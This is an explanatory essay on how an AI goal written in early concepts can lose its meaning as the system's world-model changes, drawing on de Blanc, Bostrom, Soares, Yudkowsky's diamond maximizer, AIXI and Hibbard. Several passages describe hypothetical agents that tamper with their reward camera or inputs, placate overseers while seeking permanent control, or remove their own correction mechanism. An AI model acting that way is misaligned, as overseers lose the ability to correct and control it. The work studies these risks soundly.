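# Specifying a goal for an AI before its concepts have formed

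## The problem: the goal must be written before the concepts exist

Designers of an artificial agent normally have to specify what it should bring about in the world. If they do this early, they write the goal in terms of the concepts the system has at the time. As the system learns, it refines some of those concepts, splits others and drops a few, but the goal still refers to the old set. Philosophers and AI researchers worked out this problem between 2011 and 2016, using a small technical vocabulary and thinking mostly of machines far more capable than any that existed then.

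A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else. *The Superintelligent Will* (Nick Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. A *utility function* is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected number. If the rule counts paperclips, the agent prefers an even chance of ten paperclips or none (five on average) to a certain four. A *world-model* is the agent's internal account of its environment, which it uses to predict the effects of its actions. A machine that controls a heater might use one to predict how warm the room will be an hour after it switches the heater on.

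The *ontology* of a world-model is the set of things, properties and states that the model uses to describe the world. The heater's controller could represent the room as one body of air with a temperature, or as many atoms with positions and speeds, and get the same forecast from either. A *seed AI* is an early system that its makers expect to improve itself, or to build successors, until it far exceeds its starting ability. For example, a program might write a better learning algorithm and then use that algorithm to write an even better one. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) traces the idea to the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop on AI and to I. J. Good's 1965 suggestion that such improvement could lead to further improvement. A seed AI is the hard case for anyone writing a goal, because it starts with the poorest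 concepts and those concepts will change the most.

### From temperature to happiness

The problem got its first name from de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, a short paper from the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). De Blanc assumed that a goal takes the form of a utility function over the states in an agent's ontology. He then imagined an agent schooled in classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility depends on temperature, and temperature depends on the movement of atoms. Now the agent adopts quantum physics. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in the new model, which may contain no reference to them at all, so the chain from utility to temperature to atoms ends in nothing. De Blanc called this an *ontological crisis*: the old goal may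 not be well defined in the new ontology, and the agent cannot plan towards it until something settles what the goal now means. (He also offered a mathematical method for translating the goal, which he himself called ad hoc.)

Bostrom took up the point the following year in a one-sentence footnote to a passage on when an agent might alter its own final goals. Citing de Blanc, he added that an agent whose ontology changes might also rewrite its goal representation to fit the new one. He did not say there whether the rewritten goal would still be what the designers had wanted.

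Bostrom (2014) states the problem more fully in *Superintelligence*. A programmer wants to give a seed AI a goal that people would recognize as worthwhile, such as happiness. To express this goal as a utility function, the programmer needs a rule that gives every possible world a number in proportion to the happiness it contains. No programming language has "happiness" as a built-in term, so the programmer must define it. Bostrom tries a philosopher's paraphrase, "enjoyment of the potentialities inherent in our human nature", but this replaces one undefined term with several. The programmer must keep defining terms until the definition contains only mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers, which the machine can work with directly.

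A memory address is connected to happiness only through what the system stores there. Suppose the programmer found where a system early in its learning represents smiling faces or contented people, and defined the goal in terms of that location. The definition would work only as long as the system kept that representation, and nothing requires a learning system to keep it. The goal is therefore exposed to the crisis de Blanc describes.

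Goals less contested than happiness are also hard to specify. Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, considers a machine that is to make as many paperclips as possible. He asks whether staples count, or a clip 20 nanometres long that is too small to hold any paper, or one so flimsy that it would snap on first use, or one inside a computer simulation. Giving the machine a sample and asking for more things like it leaves open what "like" means, since an object could resemble the sample in its shape, its history or the dust on its surface. These questions matter because the machine searches for the easiest way to raise the count.

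Nobody can write by hand a rule for recognizing a cat in a video, so engineers train a recognizer on labelled examples. Nate Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, considers doing the same for values and finds that the difficulty remains. The labels refer to things in the world, so the system needs a method for finding those things in its own world-model, and the method must keep working when the model changes.

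### Why the goal cannot wait

Bostrom objects to the obvious remedy of waiting to write the goal until the system has the concept of happiness. An unintelligent agent may be unable to represent any humanly meaningful value, but a superintelligent one may be able to resist any attempt to change its motives.

One can expect a machine to resist changes to its goals without attributing human feelings to it. Bostrom argued in 2012 that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, which gives it a reason to prevent changes to them. He allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that changes a goal to win the trust of others or because it wants to become a different kind of agent. Soares describes programmers using labelled examples to teach a system what to value. So far, the system gives high ratings to outcomes full of cheap animatronic figures that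 imitate happy people. It can predict that more examples would lower those ratings and lead it to build fewer figures, which is a loss by its current ratings. If it can remove the part of itself that learns from the examples, it might well do so. Soares knew of no complete proposal for a system that would reliably leave such a mechanism alone.

*Superintelligence 20*, a guide written for a reading group on Bostrom's book, suggests that a machine has to be switched on before it can understand its goal because a system acquires concepts by dealing with the world for a time. Better design might make a system more intelligent, but the system has to run to gain knowledge, and on Bostrom's picture a running agent already has goals of some sort. Motivational scaffolding, one of the remedies he considers, therefore gives the system a temporary goal.

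Petersen sets out an argument, which he calls Hume's dilemma, that even a very clever system could not correct a crude final goal by itself. To learn is to correct something by a standard. If the system revises its final goal by some standard, that standard was its real final goal all along. If it revises the goal by no standard, the change is arbitrary and the system has learned nothing. Petersen thinks there is a way out, because an agent might fill in a vague goal by seeking overall coherence among its beliefs and aims, and coherence is too formal to count as a goal. He grants that a coherent result need not be a good one, and cites Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

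The computer scientist Ernest Davis rejected this framing in a critique that *Superintelligence 20* quotes at length. He argued that computer vision is also hopeless if one thinks of it as shuffling registers, yet Bostrom assumes that AI researchers will solve it. Davis saw no reason to treat ethics differently. He said a machine with the powers of social manipulation that Bostrom describes would need an excellent grasp of what people consider moral, and he found it hard to see the technical difficulty in then getting the machine to act on it. He suggested naming some admirable people, now dead, and instructing the machine to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

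Davis makes a strong case that an AI would gain the understanding, but a weaker one that understanding would give it the motive. Soares compares people who learn that natural selection "intended" sexual pleasure to serve reproduction, and who don't give up contraceptives as a result. Davis also concedes that his instruction is impossible to use until an AI has very powerful understanding, and Bostrom expects that by then the machine will already have a goal and the means to defend it. So the two disagree mainly about whether the concept becomes available while the designers can still set the goal. Bostrom assumed that it would not, but language models, which learn human concepts from text, have since put that assumption in doubt.

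### The diamond maximizer

MIRI's researchers chose diamond as their example because arguments about happiness tend to turn into arguments about what happiness is. Soares and Fallenstein use it in their 2014 research agenda to introduce *ontology identification*, the task of finding, inside a given world-model, the things that a goal written in another ontology is about. Soares uses it again in his paper on value learning, the last of six reports on the institute's research programme according to MIRI's *New report* (2015). The most exact version is in *Diamond maximizer*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky published in April 2015 on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles. He asked how one would build an agent that makes as much diamond as is physically possible, given a computer of practically unlimited power.

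Yudkowsky measures the amount of diamond by the number of carbon atoms that form covalent bonds with exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any nucleus of six protons and any number of neutrons, held together by the strong force. The utility function covers the entire history of a universe *h*:

$$U(h) = \sum_i \tau_i(h)$$

Here $\tau_i(h)$ is the time, measured along the path of carbon atom *i* through spacetime, that the atom spends bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. An atom that sits inside a diamond for a thousand years adds a thousand years to the total, while an atom on the surface adds nothing because it has fewer than four carbon neighbours.

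Choosing such a precise goal sets other difficulties aside. Nobody has to decide what is good for people, and a good enough definition of diamond leaves the agent little room to satisfy the wording of the goal with something its makers would not recognize as diamond. The agent also has unlimited computing power, so a failure cannot be blamed on a slow machine. Yudkowsky then simplifies the problem further by considering an agent that does not need to reason about its own workings or about other agents that can predict it. He suggests that the main remaining difficulty is ontology identification. If nobody can describe even this agent, the complexity of human values cannot be the only reason goals are hard to specify.

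Even a definition this precise can be written wrongly. The page once said that each carbon atom in diamond has three carbon neighbours instead of four, which is the number for graphite, until a reader, Malcolm Ocean, questioned it. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, doubted in a comment that the diamond problem was much easier than the one people really care about. If he is right, the diamond problem is less useful as a stepping stone, but the example still demonstrates the same point.

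In Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, Yudkowsky separates two kinds of ignorance that the definition doesn't resolve. The programmers may not know what diamond ultimately consists of, since protons consist of quarks and quarks may consist of something else. Or they may know what diamond is but not where the agent's model represents it. He expects the second kind to cause trouble first, because long before a machine discovers new physics, it is likely to find a more efficient way to store what it already knows. A goal written for the old format will then refer to nothing, or to the wrong thing. He calls the repair *utility rebinding*, which means reattaching the terms of a utility function to a changed world-model so that the function still tracks the same external facts. In 2015 he had no candidate formula for it.

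### Four conditions for a solution

The works of these years contain, between them, four conditions by which one can judge any proposed solution.

1. *The goal is defined in the new ontology.* This is what fails in de Blanc's crisis. It is a weak demand, because a utility function that gives every state of the new model a value of zero meets it and leaves the agent with no reason to prefer any action to any other.

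2. *The goal tracks the same external facts.* De Blanc objected to rewarding an agent through a signal because the signal is only a proxy for the changes that its builders care about. An agent that wants to receive pictures of diamonds can get them, as Yudkowsky notes, by seizing control of its own webcam.

3. *The goal survives changes that nobody foresaw.* A programmer who knows nuclear physics can write in advance that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, and this covers one revision. Yudkowsky points out that people have known about quantum fields for less than a century, which is a poor basis for assuming that no further revision will come.

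4. *The programmers need not understand every later model.* De Blanc observed that anyone who assigns utilities by hand must be able to comprehend the ontology in question. Programmers usually comprehend an ontology that they designed, and may not comprehend one that an agent learned from experience. A team that inspected the system after every change and rewrote the goal could keep it on course only for as long as they could follow what they were reading.

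A goal can easily meet some of these conditions by failing another. A goal about sensor readings stays well defined through any revolution in physics, because the format of the readings doesn't change, and the programmers don't have to do anything later on. But such a goal is no longer about diamonds. Defining the goal in terms of atoms keeps it about diamonds, but this works only until the system stops representing the world as atoms.

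## Choosing what the goal is defined over: sensor readings, world histories or model contents

The designer of a utility function first chooses whether it assigns numbers to the agent's sensor readings, the history of the outside world, or the contents of the agent's model of that world. De Blanc defined utility over the states in the agent's model, so a new model could leave the goal undefined. The best-developed mathematical theory of an ideal agent avoids this problem by defining the goal over sensor readings.

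### Sensor readings and reward

The theory starts from a problem of pure prediction. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff imagined an agent that receives one bit per turn from an unknown source and has to predict the next one. The source may be any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, gives a compact account of the solution, known as Solomonoff induction. Each program *M* that could be the source starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell(M)}$, where $\ell(M)$ is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. The predictor discards any program whose output contradicts the bits *x* seen so far. The probability of a 1 is then the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs whose next output is 1:

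$$P(1 \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{M \text{ outputs } x \text{, then } 1} 2^{-\ell(M)}}{\sum_{M \text{ outputs } x} 2^{-\ell(M)}}$$

Suppose only two programs survive, one of 10 bits that predicts a 1 and one of 12 bits that predicts a 0. The shorter has four times the weight, so the predictor gives a 1 a probability of 80 percent. If a 0 arrives, the shorter program is eliminated and the longer one has all the weight. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if a computable process generates the bits, the predictions converge to the true probabilities.

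The weights express Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, illustrates this with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost everyone continues it with 10, although the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ gives the same four numbers and then 58.

Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, extended the scheme in 2000 to an agent that also acts. In each cycle the agent sends an action to the environment and receives an observation, such as a camera image, together with a number called the reward. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, condenses the resulting agent, AIXI, into one line. With the weights of the programs collected in a single term *W*, the line is:

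$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \, W$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. *W* is the combined weight of all programs that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, would return exactly these observations *o* and rewards *r*. Every extra bit of length halves a program's weight. The square brackets contain the total reward from the present cycle *k* to the final cycle *m*. The alternating sums and maxima cover each cycle in turn, with the sums averaging over what the environment might return and the maxima selecting the agent's best action. AIXI then takes the first action of the best plan. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but Hutter reports that an approximation learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man without being given the rules.

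Legg and Hutter explain why they chose a reward. An agent with a built-in goal would be limited to that goal, and an agent that learned its goal from an explanation would have to understand language, which even a dog does poorly. A reward only indicates how good the present situation is, so an agent can use it before it has any concepts. They then define the universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ as

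$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

Here *E* is the set of computable environments in which total reward never exceeds 1, $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because chess is one environment among infinitely many, and AIXI has the highest possible score. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses AIXI as the theoretical upper bound on intelligence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weights, but that dispute doesn't affect the choice of goal, because an agent with different weights would make different predictions but still maximize reward.

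A goal of this kind avoids de Blanc's crisis. AIXI considers only programs that output observations and rewards in the fixed format, whatever they compute internally. As Hutter remarks, any ontology in AIXI is implicit in the programs. If the agent has been predicting its rewards with a program that simulates classical atoms and an observation rules that program out, the agent relies on other programs instead, perhaps one that simulates quantum fields. It still reads the reward from the same place in the output, so nobody has to translate the goal or know what the new program represents.

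This guarantee depends on an input channel that stays fixed whatever the agent learns. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls agents "dualistic" if they interact with their environment only through fixed inputs and outputs, as someone playing a video game does through the screen and controller. A physical machine is part of its environment and has no such boundary. Once it models its own wiring, "the reward" could mean a number in a register, a voltage on a wire or a teacher pressing a button, and the formula does not specify which.

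### Why reward favours control of the sensor

AIXI ignores what its programs represent, so its goal still applies when its model of physics changes. But this also means that the goal doesn't refer to anything outside the agent. Soares imagines an agent whose input is a video stream and whose reward is above zero only when smiling human faces appear in the video. If the agent is good at getting reward, it will probably put a photograph of many smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there.

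People could punish the agent whenever they notice it interfering with the camera, but Soares expects this to work only for a time. Once the agent has learned that people control the reward, its best plan is to keep them content while it looks for a way to take permanent control. Making the camera harder to fool doesn't remove the incentive either, because the agent still looks for the easiest way to trigger the reward. Soares gives a real example from an evolutionary search for an oscillating circuit, which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described in 2002. The search produced a circuit that used tracks on its board as a radio and amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. The circuit had no plans and no teacher to deceive, so the example supports only the claim that a search will exploit any route that satisfies the measurement.

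Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, put the argument in mathematical form. They gave an AIXI-like agent the option of a "delusion box", a device that lets it rewrite its own inputs. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, an article that appeared in a journal the following year, restates their reasoning. Let *P* be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and let *r* be the average reward it expects without using it, where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth at least *P*. Not using it is worth at most $rP + (1 - P)$, which generously assumes full reward if there is no box. The agent therefore prefers the box whenever

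$$P > rP + (1 - P), \quad \text{that is,} \quad P > \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

For an agent that earns 0.8 honestly, the threshold is about 83 percent. The threshold is below 100 percent for any *r* below 1, and the agent can explore until it is as confident as it likes that a real box exists. Ring and Orseau reached the same conclusion for agents that seek a goal defined by their observations and agents that seek to predict their observations correctly, but not for agents that seek knowledge. Hibbard points out that their arguments are not complete proofs.

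In 2012, Hutter doubted that AIXI would tamper with its reward. He compared tampering to taking drugs and thought the agent would soon die and so collect little reward in the long run, although he referred readers to Ring and Orseau. His objection applies to an agent that neglects its own survival. The agent in Soares's example keeps itself running and secures the camera, so it can expect high reward for a long time.

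*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the sum of rewards in AIXI-like agents with a general class of utility functions. A designer can then assign value to any pattern in the record of everything the agent has done and observed. That alone is not enough to specify a goal about diamonds, because the designer would still need a function that works out from this record how many diamonds there are.

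### World histories

Soares concludes that a measure of success must depend on both what happened in the environment and what the agent observed. In his report, another of the six from MIRI, he treats Hutter's scheme as an "interaction problem" with three parts: a set of possible environments, a score for the agent in each one, and a weight on each one. Hutter's environments are all Turing machines that turn actions into observations, his score is the sum of the rewards, and his weights favor simpler machines. Soares objects most directly to how Hutter scores the agent.

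A version that scores diamonds is easy to write down in outline. If *M* is the environment's program and *h* is the record of its interaction with agent *A*, the score would be

$$\text{Score}(A) = \sum_M 2^{-\ell(M)} \, D(M, h)$$

where *D* is the amount of diamond. But *D* has inputs of the wrong type. Yudkowsky's formula for diamond sums over carbon atoms, and neither a program nor a list of actions and observations comes with a list of carbon atoms. In Hutter's setting, however, the program and the list are all that an environment history consists of.

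Three programs might predict the same webcam pictures of a stone. One might simulate every atom, another might store the shape and colour of the surface, and a third might compress earlier pictures and extrapolate from them. One can count atoms directly only in the first program, and only if one knows how it stores them. Restricting AIXI to programs that simulate atoms would solve the problem of format, but it would exclude any world made of something else.

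Soares thinks it plausible that any detailed model of a world containing diamonds has parts that roughly correspond to atoms. Similarly, a model of atoms has no basic object called water, but people can still recognize water in it. But he expects the correspondence between atoms and a quantum model to be convoluted and full of doubtful cases.

In their research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein state the problem of ontology identification as two questions. Given a goal specified in some ontology, and a world-model, how can one identify the goal's ontology in the model? What types of world-model allow this? Answering the first requires a method that works on an existing model. The second lets the designer choose a kind of model that makes the method possible, perhaps by restricting the hypotheses the agent may consider. Soares and Fallenstein answer neither question, but they observe that finding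 atoms in a program that simulates atomic physics is a different task from finding them in one that simulates quantum physics.

A score based on the world's history raises another difficulty, because the agent is part of that history. Soares illustrates this with the *Heating Up* game. An agent faces a box of ten prizes and may take one. It can get all ten by cracking the box open, but this takes a very large amount of computation, and the box destroys the prizes if it detects too much heat from the agent. The result depends on how much the agent's hardware warms up while it computes, which Hutter's framework cannot represent because its agents affect the environment only through the actions they output.

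The set of possible environments also has to include the real one. A predictor that considers only programs running for at most *t* steps per turn must run for more than *t* steps, so it gives zero probability to any world that contains the predictor. The set also shouldn't be limited to worlds that obey present-day physics, which may be revised. A broader set is more likely to contain the real world, but it also contains more programs in which nobody knows how to find a diamond. *Embedded Agency* still listed ontological crises among the open problems four years later.

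### Contents of a learned model

Hibbard proposes that an agent could first learn a model of its environment and then compute utility from that model. He compares this to his concern for his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. He bases this judgment on his mental model of the dogs, built from past observations. Since he cares about them, he has a reason to keep that model accurate.

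The first step selects the program that best explains the interaction record *h*:

$$\lambda(h) := \arg\max_{q \in Q} P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

Here $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that program *q* would produce the record, and $\rho(q)$ is the program's prior probability, which is higher for shorter programs. Call the winning program $q_0$. The second step computes utility from the states that this program passes through:

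$$u(h) := \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\, u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

Each *z* is one possible history of the model's internal states, including facts that the agent has never observed. The agent calculates how good each history would be and weights the result by the history's probability. Until time step *M*, the agent uses a separate training utility function to learn about its environment. It then switches to the model-based function, although it may continue to learn.

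Like reward, *u* is formally a function of the interaction record, but it uses the record as evidence about the world, which changes the value of the delusion box. Hibbard demonstrates this in a tiny world with three on/off variables, *s*, *r* and *v*. The agent normally sees *s* and *v* but can overwrite both readings with any values. It scores 1 when its action matches *r*, which it can't see, and 0 otherwise. The variables usually repeat a cycle of seven states, but each step has a 1 percent chance of a disturbance.

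Two variables have only four combinations, so they can't account for a cycle of seven, and the agent has to infer a third. Hibbard also wrote a short program that tested 1,458 simple candidate models, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle. Once the agent learns these rules, it can estimate *r* from its readings of *s* and *v*. Overwriting the readings would stop it from noticing disturbances and make its estimates worse, so it leaves them alone. In a second example, the agent can expect a long-run score of 0.875 if it keeps observing, against 0.5 if it overwrites its observation.

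These are two examples, and Hibbard says he has not proved the result for a broad class of agents. He also notes an exception for worlds without chance events, where an agent that has learned an accurate model can predict everything and has no further reason to value observation.

Attaching the goal to the model is a harder problem. The designer writes the utility function before the model exists, so the function has to contain *specifications*, which are descriptions that the agent matches to structures in the model after learning it. In the first example, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", which works because the model contains exactly one such variable. If the agent later found that *r* was really two hidden variables, the description would fit both, and the utility function would not determine which one the goal refers to.

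Hibbard distinguishes cases by what the designer knows in advance. For chess, the designer can program the whole model and use it to define the goal. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, a model-based goal is impossible. The physical world falls in between, and for it Hibbard suggests specifications made of text, images, sounds or mathematical descriptions. For example, an agent might score 1 when John Smith is healthy. It would have to find both John Smith and his health in a model it had built itself. Hibbard does not describe how to do this, and he assumes that the utility function includes a working matching algorithm. He cites research on recognizing people and objects, but recognizing John Smith in a photograph is not the same as finding him in a world-model. If nothing matches, the agent may fail, or it may keep learning in case it finds a match later.

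He also proves that an agent will not choose to replace its own utility function, assuming that it makes a change only for a strict gain and that the environment cannot read or alter its program. The result holds whether or not the match is correct, so if the matching algorithm has attached "John Smith" to the wrong person, the proof gives no reason to expect the agent to correct the error.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a companion web page, concedes that the method needs an accurate model, but replies that inaccurate models cause simpler disasters anyway, as when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. The reply is fair for ordinary errors but doesn't cover ontological shifts, because an agent may lose track of diamonds when it replaces a classical model with a more accurate quantum one.

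### The options against the four conditions

| Condition | Sensor readings | World history | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal is defined in the new ontology | Yes | Only if a method can find the goal's objects in the new description | Only if the specification has a clear match |
| The goal tracks the same external facts | No | Yes, if the method finds the right objects | Yes, if the match is right and the model accurate |
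| The goal survives unforeseen changes | Yes, while the input channel stays fixed | Unknown without a method | Not guaranteed, since the match may change or fail |
| Programmers need not understand later models | Yes | Unknown without a method | Yes, if matching is automatic and their description still fits |

Sensor readings do best on three of the four conditions, but a designer who wants diamonds needs the remaining one. The other two options differ mainly in who can use them. Hibbard points out that an agent can't compute utility from the actual state of its environment because it has access only to its own model. A score based on the world's history is therefore most useful as a standard for someone else to judge the agent by, while the agent has to work from a learned model. The judge would also need a model of the world and would have to find the diamonds in it.

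## How a goal term loses its referent

A designer can allow an agent only models built out of atoms, so that the designer can find the diamonds in any model the agent adopts. On Arbital, Yudkowsky works through what such an agent would do in our universe, where atoms are not fundamental. The agent's goal stays exactly as written, but the word "carbon" in that goal loses its *referent*, the thing in the world that a term picks out.

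### AIXI-atomic

Yudkowsky imagines programmers who know about atoms but not what is inside them. Their machine stores each atom as an element number, such as 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms bonded to it. A carbon atom inside a diamond is a 6 with a list of exactly four other 6s, and the programmers can write a utility function that counts such entries. To make sure the count always works, they restrict the machine to world-models of this kind.

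Yudkowsky calls the resulting agent AIXI-atomic. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, considers every program that might explain its observations, whereas AIXI-atomic considers only programs that simulate a universe of classical atoms. Yudkowsky sets two difficulties aside. Classical physics gets some familiar phenomena wrong, such as the light that hot objects give off, so he lets the simulated atoms follow patched rules that reproduce everything the programmers have observed so far. The agent also has to know where it is in each simulated universe, so he supposes that each one contains a single computer of unlimited power, which runs the agent, and that a fixed rule turns the simulated light falling on the computer's webcam into webcam data.

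The agent then works in a cycle:

1. It starts with a probability for each atomic universe.
2. It compares the webcam data that each universe predicts with the data it receives, and adjusts the probabilities.
3. For each possible action, it counts the diamond-bound carbon atoms in each universe's future and averages the counts by probability, assuming that it will go on choosing in the same way.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected count over some finite period.

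Suppose this agent runs in our universe, with one such computer added. As long as the patched-up rules predict the webcam data, the agent has good reason to make ordinary diamonds. Then it sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics, which those rules fail to predict. A person would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, but AIXI-atomic can't, because none of its hypotheses contains a proton. It has to look for the simplest universe of atoms that would produce the same data.

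The agent could keep adding exceptions to its patched-up rules, but the list would grow with every experiment. Yudkowsky expects it to adopt a different hypothesis, in which the universe contains an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam receives. The computer takes a long time to describe, but the agent needs to describe it only once, and the hypothesis then makes the same predictions as quantum physics. People would find this hypothesis silly, but it is the best explanation left for an agent that can believe only in atoms.

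A real diamond on a laboratory bench no longer adds to the count, because the agent now models it as a pattern in the giant computer's memory, and the counter counts only 6s bonded to four 6s. If those exist anywhere, they are in the outer universe that houses the computer, so the agent picks its actions for their effect on the amount of diamond there. Yudkowsky says it is not obvious what behaviour this would lead to.

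### Why disbelief and indifference look the same

One can also describe AIXI-atomic as caring only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon, meaning carbon atoms that have no parts. This describes the agent's goal, while the restriction to atomic universes describes its beliefs. Yudkowsky holds that the two descriptions are equivalent, because an agent that gives zero probability to every universe made of quarks behaves exactly like one that believes in quarks but assigns the same utility to every such universe.

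The expected-utility formula shows why. Let *A* be the set of atomic worlds and *Q* the set of quark worlds. Let $P(w)$ be the probability of world *w*, and $U(a,w)$ the utility of that world if the agent takes action *a*. Then

$$EU(a) = \sum_{w \in A} P(w)\,U(a,w) + \sum_{w \in Q} P(w)\,U(a,w)$$

If utility is a constant *c* throughout *Q*, the second sum equals $c \cdot P(Q)$ for every action. Adding the same number to every action's total doesn't change which action is best, so the best action depends only on the atomic worlds.

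An agent that rules out quarks has no second sum. Its probabilities for the atomic worlds must add up to 1, so it gives each atomic world $w$ a probability of $P(w)/P(A)$. Dividing by $P(A)$ rescales the first sum equally for every action, so the best action doesn't change. The two agents still have the same best action after new evidence, because both update the relative probabilities of any two atomic worlds in the same way. The argument works only if $P(A)$ is above zero and the agent's actions can't affect whether the world consists of quarks.

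An example with invented numbers shows how lopsided the result can be. An agent is almost certain that it lives in a quantum world, and assigns a one-in-a-million probability to an atomic universe with a giant computer in it. It can use its resources either to build a diamond factory or to send signals to whoever might be running the computer. Its utility function counts only fundamental diamond.

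| Action | Ordinary diamond, if the world is quantum | Fundamental diamond, if the computer exists | Expected amount that the goal counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the factory | 1,000,000 tonnes | 0 | 0 |
| Send the signals | 0 | 5 tonnes | 5 grams |

The agent sends the signals. Its designers would have wanted the factory, which offers an expected 999,999 tonnes of ordinary diamond, but the goal as written gives those tonnes no value. Making the computer hypothesis less likely doesn't change the choice. Even at one chance in a trillion, the signals are worth an expected five micrograms, while the factory is worth zero.

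The same equivalence makes it hard for economists to infer people's beliefs from their bets. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, describes a political expert who believes that a candidate will win an election. She thinks the victory would be such a disaster for her country that she doesn't care about any money she might collect if it happens. Anyone who inferred her beliefs from her bets would therefore get them wrong. An event is called "null" for someone who is always indifferent between the things she could receive if it occurs. The candidate's victory is null for the expert, just as it would be if she thought it impossible. *State-Dependent Utilities* makes the general point that the probabilities one infers from a person's choices depend on which outcomes one treats as constant in value.

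Correcting an agent's beliefs may therefore not change what it does. The programmers could add quantum worlds to AIXI-atomic's hypotheses, and the agent could become almost certain of them. If the counter still searched for 6s and returned zero in all those worlds, the agent would keep acting for the sake of the giant computer's universe.

Giving something zero probability is also different from never having thought of it. Schipper's *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* illustrates the difference with a buyer considering three contracts for a firm that may face a lawsuit. The first makes the buyer responsible for the lawsuit, and the second makes the seller responsible. The third also makes the seller responsible, but the buyer pays extra if no lawsuit occurs. A buyer who is certain that there will be no lawsuit is indifferent between the first two contracts but rejects the third,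 because she expects to make the extra payment. Only a buyer who has never thought of a lawsuit is indifferent among all three. AIXI-atomic resembles the certain buyer, since it acts as if the world were definitely made of atoms.

### Five kinds of change

New physics is only one of the changes that can cause problems for a goal term. In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis from the University of Tartu, Pärnpuu (2016) argues that researchers have treated a family of problems of very different difficulty as one problem. His cases and Yudkowsky's cover four kinds of change: reduction to parts, splitting, elimination and a more efficient representation. Merging is a fifth, which neither treats separately.

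Reduction to parts is easiest when there is a *bridge law*, a rule that connects a term in one theory to a term in another. The molecular theory of heat supplies such rules, and "a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons" would be one for the diamond maximizer. Pärnpuu warns that some theories have no such rules between them. Following the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, he argues that Newton's mechanics and Einstein's relativity both describe the motion of the planets well, but that their concepts have no logical relation, even where they share a name such as "mass". An agent would have to understand both theories to translate a goal from one to the other, and he considers this the hardest case.

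People can have trouble with reduction too. On Arbital, Yudkowsky compares AIXI-atomic to someone who learns that everything consists of atoms and concludes that there is no room left for love or persons. That person's desires respond to their ordinary picture of other people, but not to a description of the same people as collections of atoms.

In splitting, one old category corresponds to several new ones. Pärnpuu's examples include pain, which can arise from different patterns of brain activity, and blue eyes, which can result from different combinations of genes. A diamond maximizer that learns about neutrons finds that "carbon" covers both carbon-12 and the heavier carbon-14. The old term then has several candidate referents, and someone has to decide which ones count.

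Two concepts in a goal can also merge into one. Suppose a machine's goal gives a point for every photograph of the morning star and takes one away for every photograph of the evening star. When the machine learns that both are the planet Venus, each photograph seems to qualify for both scores. The terms still have a referent, but the goal now gives contradictory instructions about it.

Elimination leaves a term with no referent. Pärnpuu imagines people in the Middle Ages who build a machine to eradicate disease and give it a model in which witches cause disease. The machine measures its success by the level of disease, so it can eventually discover that killing witches makes no difference. Removing witches is only a means to its goal. If it were the final goal, discovering that witches don't exist would give every likely world the same utility, and the formula above would apply. LessWrong's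 *Ontological Crisis* gives the human example of a believer who loses faith in God and whose aims may then seem meaningless. Pärnpuu adds that such a person may still want to help the poor, but will need a new reason.

The remaining kind of change is in how the AI stores its beliefs, and it involves no discovery about the world. A cubic centimetre of diamond contains roughly 180 billion trillion carbon atoms, and no practical machine would store a separate token for each. Suppose the diamond maximizer starts storing the whole piece as a single record, with entries for its material, shape and volume. Its beliefs about the diamond haven't changed, but the counter finds no 6s in the record, so the diamond's value drops to zero.

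Yudkowsky expects this kind of change first. Unlike AIXI-atomic, a real machine has to describe most things in less than atomic detail, and it can improve those descriptions without new experiments. He argues only about the order of events and gives no date. Pärnpuu wrote in 2016 that the problem had not yet come up in practice, because programmers either designed a system's representation themselves or kept control of its parameters.

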